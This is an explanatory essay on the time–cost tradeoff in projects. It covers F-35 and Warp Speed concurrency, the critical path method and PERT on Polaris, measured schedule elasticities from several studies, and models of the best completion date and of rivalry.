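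The effects now show up in the fleet's readiness. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time that aircraft could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal 2025. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reported that Air Force officials attributed part of the latest drop to scarce parts, corrosion, and new jets waiting for software.

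### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, also paid for production before testing had finished, with a much better result. A new vaccine typically takes ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020). The program began in May 2020, and regulators authorized two of its six vaccines for emergency use that December. Both were about 95 percent effective in trials.

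Companies normally wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next, partly because the later stages are so expensive. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the government took on some of the financial risk so that large-scale manufacturing could begin during the trials. If a vaccine failed, the doses already made would be worthless. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* notes that development of a Merck candidate, which the government supported outside Warp Speed, ended for lack of demonstrated efficacy.

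The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, but only part of that was at risk of being wasted, because the total also covered development and distribution, and some contracts simply bought doses.

The vaccine makers kept the trials but ran them closer together. All six companies collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials, as usual. But every company that began a large phase 3 trial did so before finishing its phase 1 trial. One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Some shortcuts left regulators and companies with less information. The emergency authorizations relied on a median of two months of safety follow-up, whereas a full license typically requires at least six. One company also skipped the search for the lowest effective dose, accepting that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

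Overlapping testing with production suited vaccines better than fighters because vaccine trials were less likely to force a redesign. F-35 tests often did, which meant modifying every aircraft already built. A vaccine's phase 3 trial mostly determined whether to use or discard an existing product, so the worst likely outcome was a warehouse full of useless doses. The public received no vaccine until its trial had produced results, whereas the military took delivery of F-35s while tests were still revealing faults.

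Money could not remove every delay in vaccine production. Factories that could fill vials were scarce, and one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

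## How is a project shortened at the least cost, and what did PERT do for Polaris?

Extra money shortens a project only when it speeds up work that other work is waiting for. A vaccine program short of factories to fill its vials gains no time by hiring more chemists. But in a project with hundreds of tasks, it is hard to tell which ones are holding up the rest.

In the late 1950s, the chemical company DuPont and the US Navy each developed a method for scheduling complex projects. DuPont's critical path method also calculated the cheapest way to finish sooner. The Navy's Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) became famous for speeding up the Polaris missile, although hardly anyone on the program later admitted to using it.

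### Finding the critical path

The DuPont work began in December 1956 as an exploratory scheduling project, according to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989). James Kelley worked for the computer maker Remington Rand and Morgan Walker for DuPont. Their *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959) described the method and its first results.

A planner first lists the tasks and notes which ones must finish before others can begin. In the four-task project below, B and C can run at the same time once A is done, and D can start only when both are finished.

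| Task | Follows | Normal duration (weeks) | Crash duration (weeks) | Cost of each week saved ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 4 | 10,000 |
| B | A | 8 | 5 | 20,000 |
| C | A | 6 | 3 | 15,000 |
| D | B and C | 4 | 3 | 50,000 |

A task's normal duration is the one that costs least, and its crash duration is the shortest possible. Kelley and Walker usually drew a straight line between the two costs, because they rarely had enough data for anything better. The slope of that line is the cost of each week saved.

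Working forward through the project gives the earliest time for each task. A ends in week 6, C in week 12 and B in week 14. D can't start before week 14, so the project ends in week 18.

Working backward from week 18 gives the latest time each task can start. D must start by week 14, so C must start by week 8. C could start in week 6, so it has two weeks of slack. A, B and D have no slack. They form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, and a week's delay in any of them delays the whole project by a week.

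### Crashing the cheapest tasks

To shorten a project at the least cost, the manager speeds up the critical task that costs the least per week saved, until that task reaches its crash duration or another path becomes critical. Once two paths are critical, the manager has to shorten both at once, either by speeding up a task they share or by speeding up one task on each.

| New duration (weeks) | Task shortened | Cost of that week ($) | Total extra cost ($) |
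|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 16 | A | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 15 | B | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 14 | B | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 13 | B and C | 35,000 | 95,000 |
| 12 | D | 50,000 | 145,000 |

C is cheaper to shorten than B, but shortening it at the start would have saved no time because it had slack. That slack is gone once the project is down to 14 weeks. Saving another week then means shortening both B and C, which still costs less than shortening D. At 12 weeks, A, B and D have all reached their limits, so the project can't get any shorter.

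A manager who crashed every task would also finish in 12 weeks, but would pay $175,000. The additional $30,000 would only make C finish two weeks before B, when its results could not yet be used.

The project's time-cost curve is convex even though each task has a constant cost per week saved. The tasks that are cheap to shorten run out, and as more paths become critical, saving another week can require paying to shorten several tasks at once. So convexity doesn't depend on diminishing returns within a task, which most of the early network studies assumed, as Scherer noticed.

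Shortening a project at the least cost depends on being able to buy time in small amounts. Kelley gave the example of concrete, where a builder can choose an ordinary mix or a quick-setting one but nothing in between. If the quick-setting mix saved three weeks for a fixed price, the first week would cost the full price and the next two would be free. Kelley and Walker treated such choices as continuous and rounded the answers afterward.

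The rule is harder to apply by hand in a large network, where the cheapest next step may include slowing down a task the manager has already paid to speed up. Kelley and the mathematician D. R. Fulkerson each published a solution to the general case in 1961. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling: Mathematical Basis*, Kelley used methods designed for network flows. If each critical task is a pipe whose width is its cost per week saved, the cheapest set of tasks to shorten is the narrowest bottleneck. In the example at 14 weeks, B and C have a combined width of 35 and D has a width of 50, so B and C are the bottleneck. *Optimum Time Compression in Project Scheduling* later extended the calculation to tasks whose costs follow a smooth curve.

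All these figures leave out overheads. If running the example project costs $15,000 a week in rent and management, the overheads saved exceed the cost of cutting each of the first two weeks but not the third, so the cheapest schedule is 16 weeks. With overheads of $25,000 a week, the cheapest schedule is 14 weeks.

### DuPont's results

DuPont first tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant. A team of six engineers divided the work into 393 jobs and planned it separately from the company's usual schedulers. Computer calculations showed that the plant could be ready two months earlier than authorized at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for 1 percent more in variable direct costs.

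Shortening the project cost so little because only about 10 percent of the jobs were critical. Kelley and Walker thought that a manager who didn't know which jobs these were, if pressed to save four months, would have quoted many times the cost and then rushed every job. The usual schedulers had also missed three of the seven deliveries that could delay the project.

These savings were hypothetical because DuPont did not use the team's schedules to run the project. Kelley and Walker also conceded that the two free months might only reflect errors or padding in the original estimate.

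DuPont's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, provides better evidence because it put the schedules into practice. The plant made a chemical that could detonate by itself, so crews had to stop production to do most maintenance. The new method cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93. Kelley and Walker expected that speeding up the critical jobs would cut it to 78.

The 32 hours already saved came mainly from better planning, so Louisville had been operating above its time-cost curve and could save time without paying extra for speed. According to Kelley and Walker, the extra production paid for developing the method five times over. But they were assessing their own invention, and they compared shutdowns before and after the change without a similar plant as a control.

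The calculation also ignored limits on the number of workers available. One schedule required 27 mechanics when the company had eight, and spreading out their work made the critical path about 20 percent longer. A manager who crashes tasks without checking for such shortages may spend more money without finishing the project sooner.

### PERT's three estimates

The Navy's Special Projects Office, which ran the Polaris program, began work on PERT on January 27, 1958, with the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton and the missile builder Lockheed. PERT came six to twelve months after DuPont's method, but the PERT team coined the term "critical path", according to Mosaic Projects' *A Brief History of Scheduling*.

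Most jobs in a plant shutdown recur every time, so foremen know roughly how long they take. Engineers developing a new missile had much less experience to draw on. The U.S. Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) therefore asked them for three estimates of each task's duration: an optimistic one (a), a most likely one (m) and a pessimistic one (b). PERT turned these into an average and a measure of uncertainty:

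expected time = (a + 4m + b) / 6

variance = ((b − a) / 6)²

If a test would take 4 weeks at best, 6 most likely and 14 at worst, its expected time is 7 weeks. The variance is about 2.8, so the standard deviation is about 1.7 weeks. The expected time is longer than the most likely time because the test could run over by much more than it could finish early.

PERT then added the expected times and variances along the longest path and used a normal curve to estimate the chance of meeting a date. In the Navy's illustration, the final event was expected in week 92, with a variance of 38. The chance of finishing by the planned date, week 82, was 5 percent. Moving the date to week 90, as suggested, raised it to about 37 percent.

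Even these odds could be too favorable, because the pessimistic estimate was supposed to exclude "acts of God". Under the Navy's instructions, these included the failure of a research project that every expert had expected to succeed.

PERT's time estimates were also too short wherever paths merged. Suppose two tasks each take either 4 or 8 weeks, with equal chances, and a third task can't start until both are finished. Each of the first two takes 6 weeks on average, so under PERT the third would be expected to start after 6 weeks. But the chance that both finish in 4 weeks is one in four. Otherwise the third task starts after 8 weeks, so the average wait is 7. With five such tasks instead of two, the average wait is almost 8 weeks.

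The Navy team understood that an event occurs when the last of the tasks before it finishes, but to simplify the calculation it followed only the path with the longest expected time. Kelley and Walker pointed out in 1959 that this made the computed dates too early. They suggested using the full range of possible times for each task instead.

The error is small when one path is much longer than the others and grows when several are about equally long. Crashing increases the error because shortening the longest path brings it closer in length to the others. The four-task example has one critical path when the project takes 18 weeks, but two when it is shortened to 14 weeks or less. PERT therefore understates the chance that a crash schedule will slip.

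PERT dealt only with time, whereas the critical path method also dealt with cost. The Navy team considered looking for the best schedule, but found no satisfactory way to weigh time, resources and technical performance against one another. PERT could show an admiral that a date was unlikely to be met, but not which task would be cheapest to speed up. DuPont could identify that task because it had wage rates and construction estimates for each job.

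### How Polaris finished early

Polaris was to be a nuclear missile that a submarine could launch while submerged. In November 1955 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, ordered the creation of the Special Projects Office, and Rear Admiral William Raborn took charge of it that December. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026) recounts that Burke told Raborn to shorten the schedule as much as possible. By 1961 the program involved about 250 prime contractors and 9,000 subcontractors.

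Raborn originally had eight years, but the missile was ready in July 1960, about three years early, and the submarine *George Washington* left on the first Polaris patrol on November 15. The program was among the most expensive the federal government had ever undertaken, according to a summary of political scientist Harvey Sapolsky's history of it. PERT did not track costs, so it could not show how much of the money was spent to save time.

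The Navy gave PERT much of the credit for Polaris's speed. Raborn said in 1959 that it had saved a year, according to *They wrote the book*, an article from the Project Management Institute. A Navy magazine ran the headline *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* in 1960. Chao still says that PERT accelerated Polaris, and cites a reported cut of 20 to 25 percent in development time from earlier expectations.

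The dates make this hard to believe. Work on PERT started more than two years after Burke's order, and in July 1958 the Navy was still applying it only to selected parts of the program. Less than two years after work on the method began, Raborn was claiming that it had saved a year. The larger figure compares Polaris with its original schedule, so it includes all the time saved, whatever the cause.

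### Who used PERT?

In *The Polaris System Development*, Sapolsky (1972) investigated how the program had actually worked, and Laufer and Russell (2014) quote the results of his interviews. None of the contractors' executives said they had used data from the original PERT system, and many assumed the Navy's technical officers had. Those officers denied it and pointed to the program evaluators. The evaluators thought the Navy's representatives at the plants used the reports, and the representatives thought it must have been someone else.

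Sapolsky concluded that PERT mainly helped Raborn's office protect itself. PERT's computers and colored charts made the program look well managed, which helped the office win money and priority and keep auditors away. In a separate chapter on PERT, Sapolsky wrote that it had "nothing directly to do" with the technical success of Polaris. Officers stopped resisting PERT once they realized that Raborn only wanted the office to appear to be using it.

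The interviews are strong evidence that few people used the reports, but they don't quite show that PERT was useless. Drawing up the network may have helped engineers plan ahead, as the Navy team had hoped in 1958, even if nobody read the computer's output. People interviewed years later may also have forgotten reports they once consulted.

PERT may also have saved time indirectly, by helping Raborn secure more money and a higher priority, which would have allowed a faster schedule. That would make it valuable to Polaris but would not show that it was a good scheduling method, and another project could not expect the same benefit from copying it.

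Sapolsky's history offers other explanations for the program's speed. Pryce (2011), in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, notes that the office did not seek a fundamental advance in technology, which helped it deliver on time and within budget. The Navy also saw an urgent strategic need for the missile, and the office was competently run. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors, so we can't say how much of the three years was due to each.

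Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, reread Sapolsky's book and asked why researchers on project management had mostly ignored its findings. According to Engwall, planning techniques give groups with different jobs something in common to work from, win the trust of outsiders, and make an uncertain future seem predictable. Charts can do all three even if their dates are wrong, so their popularity is weak evidence that they save time.

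PERT became popular. By 1962 the US government had issued 139 documents and reports on it, and by 1964 there were nearly 1,000 books and articles. In a 1965 instruction to standardize its use of PERT, the Special Projects Office observed that the defense secretary's staff was paying close attention to how new weapons were managed.

### What project management forgot

Lenfle and Loch (2010), in *Lost Roots*, argue that project managers drew the wrong lesson from the field's founding projects of the 1940s and 1950s. Those projects had goals that nobody yet knew how to reach, and they succeeded because their teams ran trials in parallel and changed plans as they learned. In the 1960s, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the Pentagon instead emphasized control, with a clear goal at the start and formal approval at the end of each phase. NASA's practices and the Project Management Institute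 then helped make this the standard way to run a project.

Lenfle and Loch believe this left project managers carrying out moderately novel projects whose goals others had already set. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes their report that experienced managers reacted with distaste when they heard how the bomb project had really worked.

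In the Navy's 1958 planning network, every task had to be carried out, and no chain of tasks could lead back to its own beginning. A team that expected to test a design, find a fault and start again would have to enter each repetition as a new task and guess how many there would be. The Navy team noted that it could represent competing approaches by using the shortest of their times instead of the longest, but it had not yet needed to.

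Crashing has the same limitation, since it only finds the cheapest way to speed up a given list of tasks. When nobody knows which approach will work, deciding what belongs on the list, such as a second prototype or a cheap early test, can matter more. The tasks in a plant shutdown are mostly known, which may be why DuPont's method did so well there.

Polaris is an awkward example for Lenfle and Loch. Although it tried some technical approaches in parallel, its aims were modest by Sapolsky's account. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, later contrasted Polaris, which concentrated on controlling the design process, with the Manhattan Project, which explored different solutions at once. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, accepted that some of the early successes might be hard to repeat with the same methods,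 because those projects served national priorities and had fewer competing interests to satisfy.

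## How much has saving time cost in measured projects?

The critical path method can price each week saved only if someone has estimated what it costs to speed up each task. A few economists have instead tried to measure what it costs to speed up whole projects. Those who asked managers what a project would have cost at another speed usually found that a one percent cut in the schedule added between one and two percent to the cost. But two researchers who analyzed the records of 459 finished oil and gas projects concluded that most could have been both faster and cheaper.

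### Asking managers

In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) observed that, outside a few areas, economists had almost no information on how much sooner extra spending could bring a new product to market. They used managers' answers to draw a time-cost curve for each of 29 product innovations. In a companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, they studied what determined the time-cost elasticity, which is the percentage increase in cost for each 1 percent reduction in time. The median elasticity was 1.75 among projects that took less than 130 percent of their minimum time.

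An elasticity is easier to picture when it is turned into money. For a small cut in the schedule,

extra cost per month saved = elasticity × average spending per month

A $60 million project that takes 30 months costs an average of $2 million a month. With an elasticity of 1.75, finishing a month earlier would add about $3.5 million to the total. When the elasticity is above one, saving a month costs more than the project's average monthly cost.

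The figure of 1.75 applies only to projects that were already fairly close to their minimum time, but later writers tend to omit this condition. For example, Lee's *The Effect of Market-Entry Timing on a Firm’s Speed and Cost* (2023) gives it as the average effect of accelerating a project.

In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, Teece (1977) studied 20 projects in which firms set up factories abroad using American technology. For each project, Teece obtained costs for four hypothetical durations and fitted a curve to them. The elasticity was above one in 15 of the 20. It was higher for large projects, for larger firms, and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. But large firms tend to run large projects, and 20 cases are too few to separate the effects of project size and firm size with confidence. One would expect the result for new technology if haste costs more when people know less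 about what they are building.

Graves (1989) reviewed the field in *The time-cost tradeoff in research and development* and found that elasticities usually fell between one and two. At those values, cutting a schedule by 10 percent raises the cost by roughly 11 to 23 percent. The elasticity of four in Putnam's software equation is well above this range, and so is an estimate of 4.3 for electrical equipment and instruments, which Lee attributes to Mansfield's 1988 research. At an elasticity of 4.3, finishing Intel's 386 microprocessor two weeks sooner would have cost an extra $8.6 million, which by the formula above implies that the project spent about $1 million a week.

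### Teece's cost function

Teece used a function that shows why a single elasticity can't describe a whole project:

C = V × exp[φ / (t/α − 1)]

Here C is the cost of finishing in time t, α is the minimum time and V is the cost without a deadline. The constant φ sets how expensive haste is. As t falls toward α, the term in square brackets and the cost both grow without limit. As t increases, the term approaches zero and the cost approaches V.

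To find the elasticity, take the logarithm of both sides:

ln C = ln V + φ / (t/α − 1)

The elasticity is the rate at which ln C rises as ln t falls. Differentiating with respect to ln t and reversing the sign gives

elasticity = φ × (t/α) / (t/α − 1)²

The result depends on how close a project is to its minimum time. V has dropped out, so the project's size matters only if it also affects φ.

A hypothetical factory has a minimum time of 20 months, a cost of $50 million without a deadline, and a φ of 0.1. At 30 months, t/α is 1.5 and the elasticity is 0.1 × 1.5 / 0.25 = 0.6. At 25 months, t/α is 1.25 and the elasticity is 0.1 × 1.25 / 0.0625 = 2.0.

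| Duration (months) | Percent of minimum time | Cost ($ million) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 150 | 61.1 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 125 | 74.6 | 2.0 |
| 22 | 110 | 135.9 | 11.0 |

The usual range of one to two covers only a narrow part of this curve, from about 27 months down to 25. Saving time would cost much less for a manager who had 40 months available, and far more for one trying to finish in 22. So two estimates may differ only because one set of projects had tighter schedules.

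The function also assumes part of the result. As long as φ is positive, a longer schedule always costs less, so the curve cannot show the overhead effect. Four answers per project are barely enough to test the curve's shape, because three constants must be fitted to them.

### How far to trust the answers

A great advantage of asking managers is that the project stays the same, as a time-cost curve requires. The manager imagines the same factory, built to the same standard by the same firm, on a different schedule.

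The other durations are still hypothetical, however. A manager who is asked about a faster version will probably picture one that goes smoothly, and so estimate what an efficient firm would pay. A manager also has a motive to defend the schedule the firm chose by saying that a shorter one would have been very expensive, and could infer from the question that there is a tradeoff to report. Mansfield and colleagues calculated how fast their projects should have gone to maximize expected profit, on the condition that the managers' estimates were correct.

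Estimates made after a project is finished should at least be better than the early forecasts of weapon costs that Marshall and Meckling studied, since the manager has seen the project through. They are probably most reliable for durations close to the real one, and less so on the steep part of the curve, which matters most to a crash program, because few managers have run a project that fast.

### Finished oil and gas projects

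Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida used records of oil and gas investments around the world from 1997 to 2010, rather than hypothetical schedules, to measure how common time compression diseconomies are, a business strategy term for the extra cost of building something up quickly. They found them in only 12 percent of the projects. The other 88 percent had negative elasticities, meaning that faster completion would have lowered their cost. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million on a project by finishing it a month sooner.

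This is the best statistical support for General Schriever's claim that the quickest approach was also the cheapest, though it comes from gas plants and refineries rather than missiles. Scherer thought Schriever had overheads in mind, but that is a strange explanation for the Air Force's ballistic missiles, which were among the most urgent projects in the country.

Priority may explain Schriever's experience better. An urgent program gets quick decisions and the first choice of engineers and suppliers, so it may waste less time and money than an ordinary program. Schriever could then have been right about missiles but not about projects in general, because a government can't give every project priority. This remains a guess, since Scherer's recollection of the meeting includes no figures from either side.

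Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida attribute their result to inefficiency. In their view, the time-cost tradeoff exists, but most firms are too far above their time-cost curves to encounter it. Suppose the factory in the table takes 40 months and costs $75 million because it is poorly managed. With better management, the firm could finish in 30 months for $61 million. It could then spend nearly all of the $14 million it saved to finish in 25 months. Anyone who compared only the original project with the final one would think that saving 15 months had cost nothing, when the last five cost about $2.7 million each.

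If that is what happens in practice, the managers' answers and the oil and gas records are compatible, because the managers described the curve and the records came from firms that had not reached it. Some details fit this explanation. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that larger firms, and those with more experienced management, were more efficient at compressing time. Teece's larger firms had higher elasticities, as they would if they had already used up the easy savings.

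### Late, expensive and difficult

Slow projects may cost more because they are harder, and not only because they are badly managed. If a builder finds soft ground under a site, the foundations take longer and cost more. The records then list the plant as both slow and expensive, although hurrying could not have made it cheaper.

The four imaginary plants below show how misleading this can be. Shortening the schedule by 10 percent adds 15 percent to the cost of each plant, but soft ground adds 50 percent to both time and cost.

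| Ground | Pace | Duration (months) | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Normal | 40 | 100 |
| Firm | Hurried | 36 | 115 |
| Soft | Normal | 60 | 150 |
| Soft | Hurried | 54 | 172.5 |

An analyst who knows the plants' durations and costs but not their ground conditions will see that the two quickest plants were also the two cheapest. Fitting a line to the logarithms of duration and cost gives an elasticity of about −0.85, although the true value on the same logarithmic basis is about 1.3 for every plant. On the analyst's advice, the owner of the 60-month plant might order it finished in 54 months, expecting to save about $13 million, but the order would add $22.5 million to the cost.

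Economists call this an identification problem, because the same records are consistent with different causes. It affects any comparison of finished projects, including the software data in which Gaffney and colleagues found one negative result. Researchers can adjust for difficulties they can observe, such as a plant's size or type, but not for unrecorded ones.

Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida also connect efficiency with a country's economic development and political stability. Poor roads, slow permits and unrest would delay a project and raise its cost however well the firm managed it. So at least part of a firm's apparent inefficiency may come from the difficulty of working in that country. The 88 percent figure is good evidence that slow oil and gas projects tend to be expensive, but much weaker evidence that a typical firm would save money by ordering its staff to hurry.

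In an ideal test, some projects would have a reason to hurry that was unrelated to their difficulty. A sudden rise in the price of a plant's product comes close, because it makes finishing early more valuable without making the plant harder to build.

### Gas plants before and after a price spike

Lee studied an industry in which such a rise took place. In the winter of 2000, American natural gas prices reached more than five times their usual level, and many firms rushed to build plants for liquefied natural gas. Lee collected data on 72 plants that began construction between 1996 and 2007 and took 41 months on average to build. To make the plants comparable, Lee adjusted each one's time and cost for its capacity, type, region and starting year. Lee also adjusted for plants that had to shut for maintenance within a year of opening, a sign that the builder might have saved time by doing poor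 work.

Among firms up to 2000, higher costs were associated with faster construction, as Mansfield and Teece would have predicted. Each additional one percent of cost went with 0.596 percent less building time. From 2001 the association was much weaker, and Lee could not distinguish it from zero. Lee suggests that firms with very different abilities had entered the industry by then, which would make the tradeoff harder to detect.

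The direction of Lee's early result is meaningful, but its size can't be compared with the earlier elasticities, even though its inverse (1 divided by 0.596, or about 1.7) is almost the same as Mansfield's figure. Lee converted months and dollars into scores that compare each plant with similar ones, then added a constant to make all the scores positive before taking logarithms. As a result, one percent of a score is not one percent of a plant's cost or duration.

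Lee also reports that firms entering after the price spike built faster and paid more than earlier entrants, as expected if they were paying for speed. But the adjustment for starting year had already removed the average difference between one year's plants and the next, which leaves little of the contrast between early and late entrants to measure. Lee's research shows that a time-cost tradeoff can appear in the same broad industry where Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida mostly found the opposite, but it doesn't establish how large it is.

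### Japanese and American firms

Differences between firms can hide the tradeoff even when no firm is unlucky. In the 1980s, many American managers worried that Japanese competitors were developing products faster. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, asked 50 Japanese and 75 American firms how the two countries compared in 1985. The table shows how much longer American firms took than Japanese ones, and how much more they spent. A minus sign means the American firms were faster or spent less.

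| Industry | Extra time, by American estimates | Extra time, by Japanese estimates | Extra cost, by American estimates | Extra cost, by Japanese estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six industries | 6% | 18% | 10% | 23% |
| Machinery | 17% | 23% | 21% | 28% |
| Instruments | 0% | 38% | 23% | 40% |
| Electrical equipment | 3% | 42% | 4% | 32% |
| Rubber | 16% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Metals | −1% | 18% | −5% | 10% |
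| Chemicals | 4% | −4% | 2% | 14% |

Overall, the Japanese firms were both faster and cheaper. The Japanese and American firms agreed closely about machinery but not about electrical equipment, where the Japanese firms reported a huge lead and the Americans hardly any. Mansfield acknowledged that executives sometimes had to estimate their rivals' times and costs, which may partly explain the disagreement.

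A second sample avoided this weakness. Mansfield matched 30 American firms with 30 Japanese firms of similar size in the same industries, and each firm reported only its own times and costs for products introduced between 1975 and 1985. The Japanese lead appeared again, but only for products based on technology from outside the firm. Firms from the two countries took about the same time and spent about the same amount when they had developed the technology themselves.

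Japanese firms needed about 25 percent less time and 50 percent less money to develop a product from outside technology than from their own. American firms saved almost no time or money, because bringing the product to market used up what they had saved in development. They spent heavily on marketing before the launch, while the Japanese firms were more likely to change the technical design and make the product much cheaper to produce. Mansfield calculated that about 60 percent of the Japanese cost advantage would disappear if American firms spent the same share of their budgets on such marketing as Japanese firms did. Some of that marketing may have increased sales, in which case the cost gap overstates how inefficient the American firms were.

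The Japanese habit of overlapping stages may also have helped, as Mansfield accepted. But overlap should also save time when a firm develops its own technology, and the Japanese firms had no lead there. They seem to have had a better time-cost curve only for adapting other people's inventions.

Pooling all these firms would show that speed and low cost went together, but an American firm could not have used that result to catch up cheaply. By the American estimates for machinery, matching a Japanese rival's launch date would have meant cutting the schedule by about 15 percent. Doing this by spending alone, with an elasticity of 1.75, would have raised the firm's costs by about 32 percent. Since the firm already spent 21 percent more than its rival, it would have spent about 59 percent more to launch on the same day.

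## How much speed is worth paying for, and what does a rival change?

A firm that spends 59 percent more than its rival to launch on the same day may still be making a good decision. That depends on the benefit stream, the value per month or year that the project yields once complete.

### The best completion date

Nelson dealt with this by putting a flat price on delay. In the fighter example, he supposed that the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved and found that building three prototypes at once was best. Including the price of delay, that plan comes to $137.3 million, while building two and then two more if needed comes to $134.8 million. At $2.5 million a month, building four at once beats both plans.

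Scherer objected in 2011 that research is an investment, so a late finish costs whatever the project would have earned in the meantime. The sponsor should therefore choose the completion date T that maximizes

∫ v(t)e^(−rt) dt, from T to H, minus C(T)

Here v(t) is the benefit per year at time t, r is the interest rate, H is the date after which the sponsor stops counting benefits, and C(T) is the time-cost curve. The term e^(−rt) converts future money into its value today.

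Finishing slightly later loses benefits at the rate v(T)e^(−rT). It also saves money at the rate −C′(T), where the minus sign appears because cost falls as T grows. At the best date the loss and the saving are equal:

−C′(T) = v(T)e^(−rT)

The sponsor should keep paying to shorten the project until saving one more month costs as much as that month would earn. If the project might fail, the sponsor should multiply those earnings by the probability of success, as in Scherer's 1966 version, so an even chance of success halves what a month is worth.

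The elasticities in the previous section give a rough way to apply the rule. Finishing the $60 million project a month early added about $3.5 million to its cost, so the speedup was worth it only if the product would earn more than that in a month. The same comparison applies to an AI company that pays to open a data center sooner.

### A worked case

Suppose that C = k/T, the yearly benefit v never changes and there is no interest. Choosing a duration of T years then costs k/T in spending and vT in benefits missed while waiting. One more year of haste costs k/T² and earns v, so the best duration is

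T = √(k/v)

Let k be 100, with money in millions of dollars. If the product earns $4 million a year, the best duration is 5 years and the project costs $20 million. If it earns four times as much, $16 million a year, the best duration halves to 2.5 years and the cost doubles to $40 million.

| Duration (years) | Project cost ($ million) | Cost plus missed benefits, v = 4 ($ million) | Cost plus missed benefits, v = 16 ($ million) |
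|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 170 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 41 | 89 |
| 2.5 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 58 | 82 |

A small mistake in choosing the schedule costs little. With v = 4, finishing in four years instead of five wastes only $1 million. Giving a very valuable project an ordinary project's schedule costs much more, since taking five years when v = 16 wastes $20 million.

The end date H affects whether the project is worth doing, but not the best duration. With v = 4, the project makes money only if the benefits last beyond year 10.

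The rule also assumes that H stays fixed when the project finishes early, so that a year saved is an extra year of benefits. This is reasonable for a product that a later technology will replace on a fixed date. But if the product will sell for ten years whenever it appears, an earlier launch only moves those ten years forward, and the gain is just the interest. At 5 percent, moving ten years of $16 million annual benefits forward by one year is worth about $6.3 million instead of $16 million. The estimated value of a month saved therefore depends on which case applies.

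### More approaches for a bigger prize

In the parallel-trial model, a laboratory should try more approaches when success is worth more. The Nth approach matters only if the others all fail, so it adds q^(N−1)(1 − q)B to the expected benefit, where q is each approach's chance of failure and B is the value of success. The laboratory should keep adding approaches until the next one would add less than it costs.

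Suppose each approach costs $1,000 and has a 5 percent chance of working, and the laboratory runs them all at once. If success is worth $100,000, it should try 32 approaches, which give an 81 percent chance of success. If success is worth $200,000, it should try 45, which raise the chance to 90 percent.

When the laboratory can also spread its trials over time, the number of trials and the schedule affect each other. A larger benefit justifies finishing sooner. That leaves more years of benefits, which justifies more trials. Scherer could not solve this with algebra, so he computed the profit from many combinations of trials and periods, for eight sizes of benefit and four chances of success. Larger benefits made more trials per period profitable.

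Profit depended heavily on the number of trials per period. Profit changed little if the number of trials and the number of periods rose or fell together, because the later trials might never happen and their costs and benefits were heavily discounted. Scherer concluded that a manager should get this year's number of trials right and plan again next year.

If a project's benefits are too small, no schedule will make it profitable. In Scherer's 2011 calculations, no plan was profitable for benefits of $7,500 a year or less when each trial had a 1 percent chance of success.

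### What a rival adds

The discussion so far has assumed a sponsor with no rivals. Scherer (1967), in *Research and Development Resource Allocation Under Rivalry*, started from that case, then added one competitor and finally many. He simplified the problem by treating the cost of each completion date as known. Much of the analysis used Cournot reactions, in which each firm chooses its best plan taking the other's as given.

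The worked case shows why a rival can make a firm hurry. Two firms each have the time-cost curve C = 100/T, and each would earn $4 million a year from new customers whatever the other does. While only one of them has the new product, it also takes $5 million a year of existing sales from the other.

A year saved is now worth $9 million to each firm, since it means either taking the other's sales for longer or losing its own for less time. Each firm therefore finishes in 3.3 years and spends $30 million, compared with 5 years and $20 million without a rival. But because both hurry, they finish together and neither takes any sales from the other. Each spends an extra $10 million to gain $6.7 million in benefits from finishing earlier, so both would be better off if they agreed to take five years.

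The incentive is stronger when a lead is permanent. Scherer (2014), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, lists several reasons why it might be. Customers may continue to think the first product is better, and the first firm to start production may reduce its costs before the others do. An established firm also risks permanently losing its market share to a rival that moves first.

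Suppose that whoever finishes first wins a lasting prize worth $30 million, on top of the $4 million a year. The value of saving a month then depends on whether it changes who wins. Finishing a day before a rival on the five-year schedule costs about $11,000 and wins the prize, but the rival can do the same. A firm would be willing to finish in as little as 19 months, at a cost of about $64 million. At that speed the extra cost of winning uses up the whole prize, so the firm would rather concede the prize and take five years than go any faster.

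### When a rival slows a firm down

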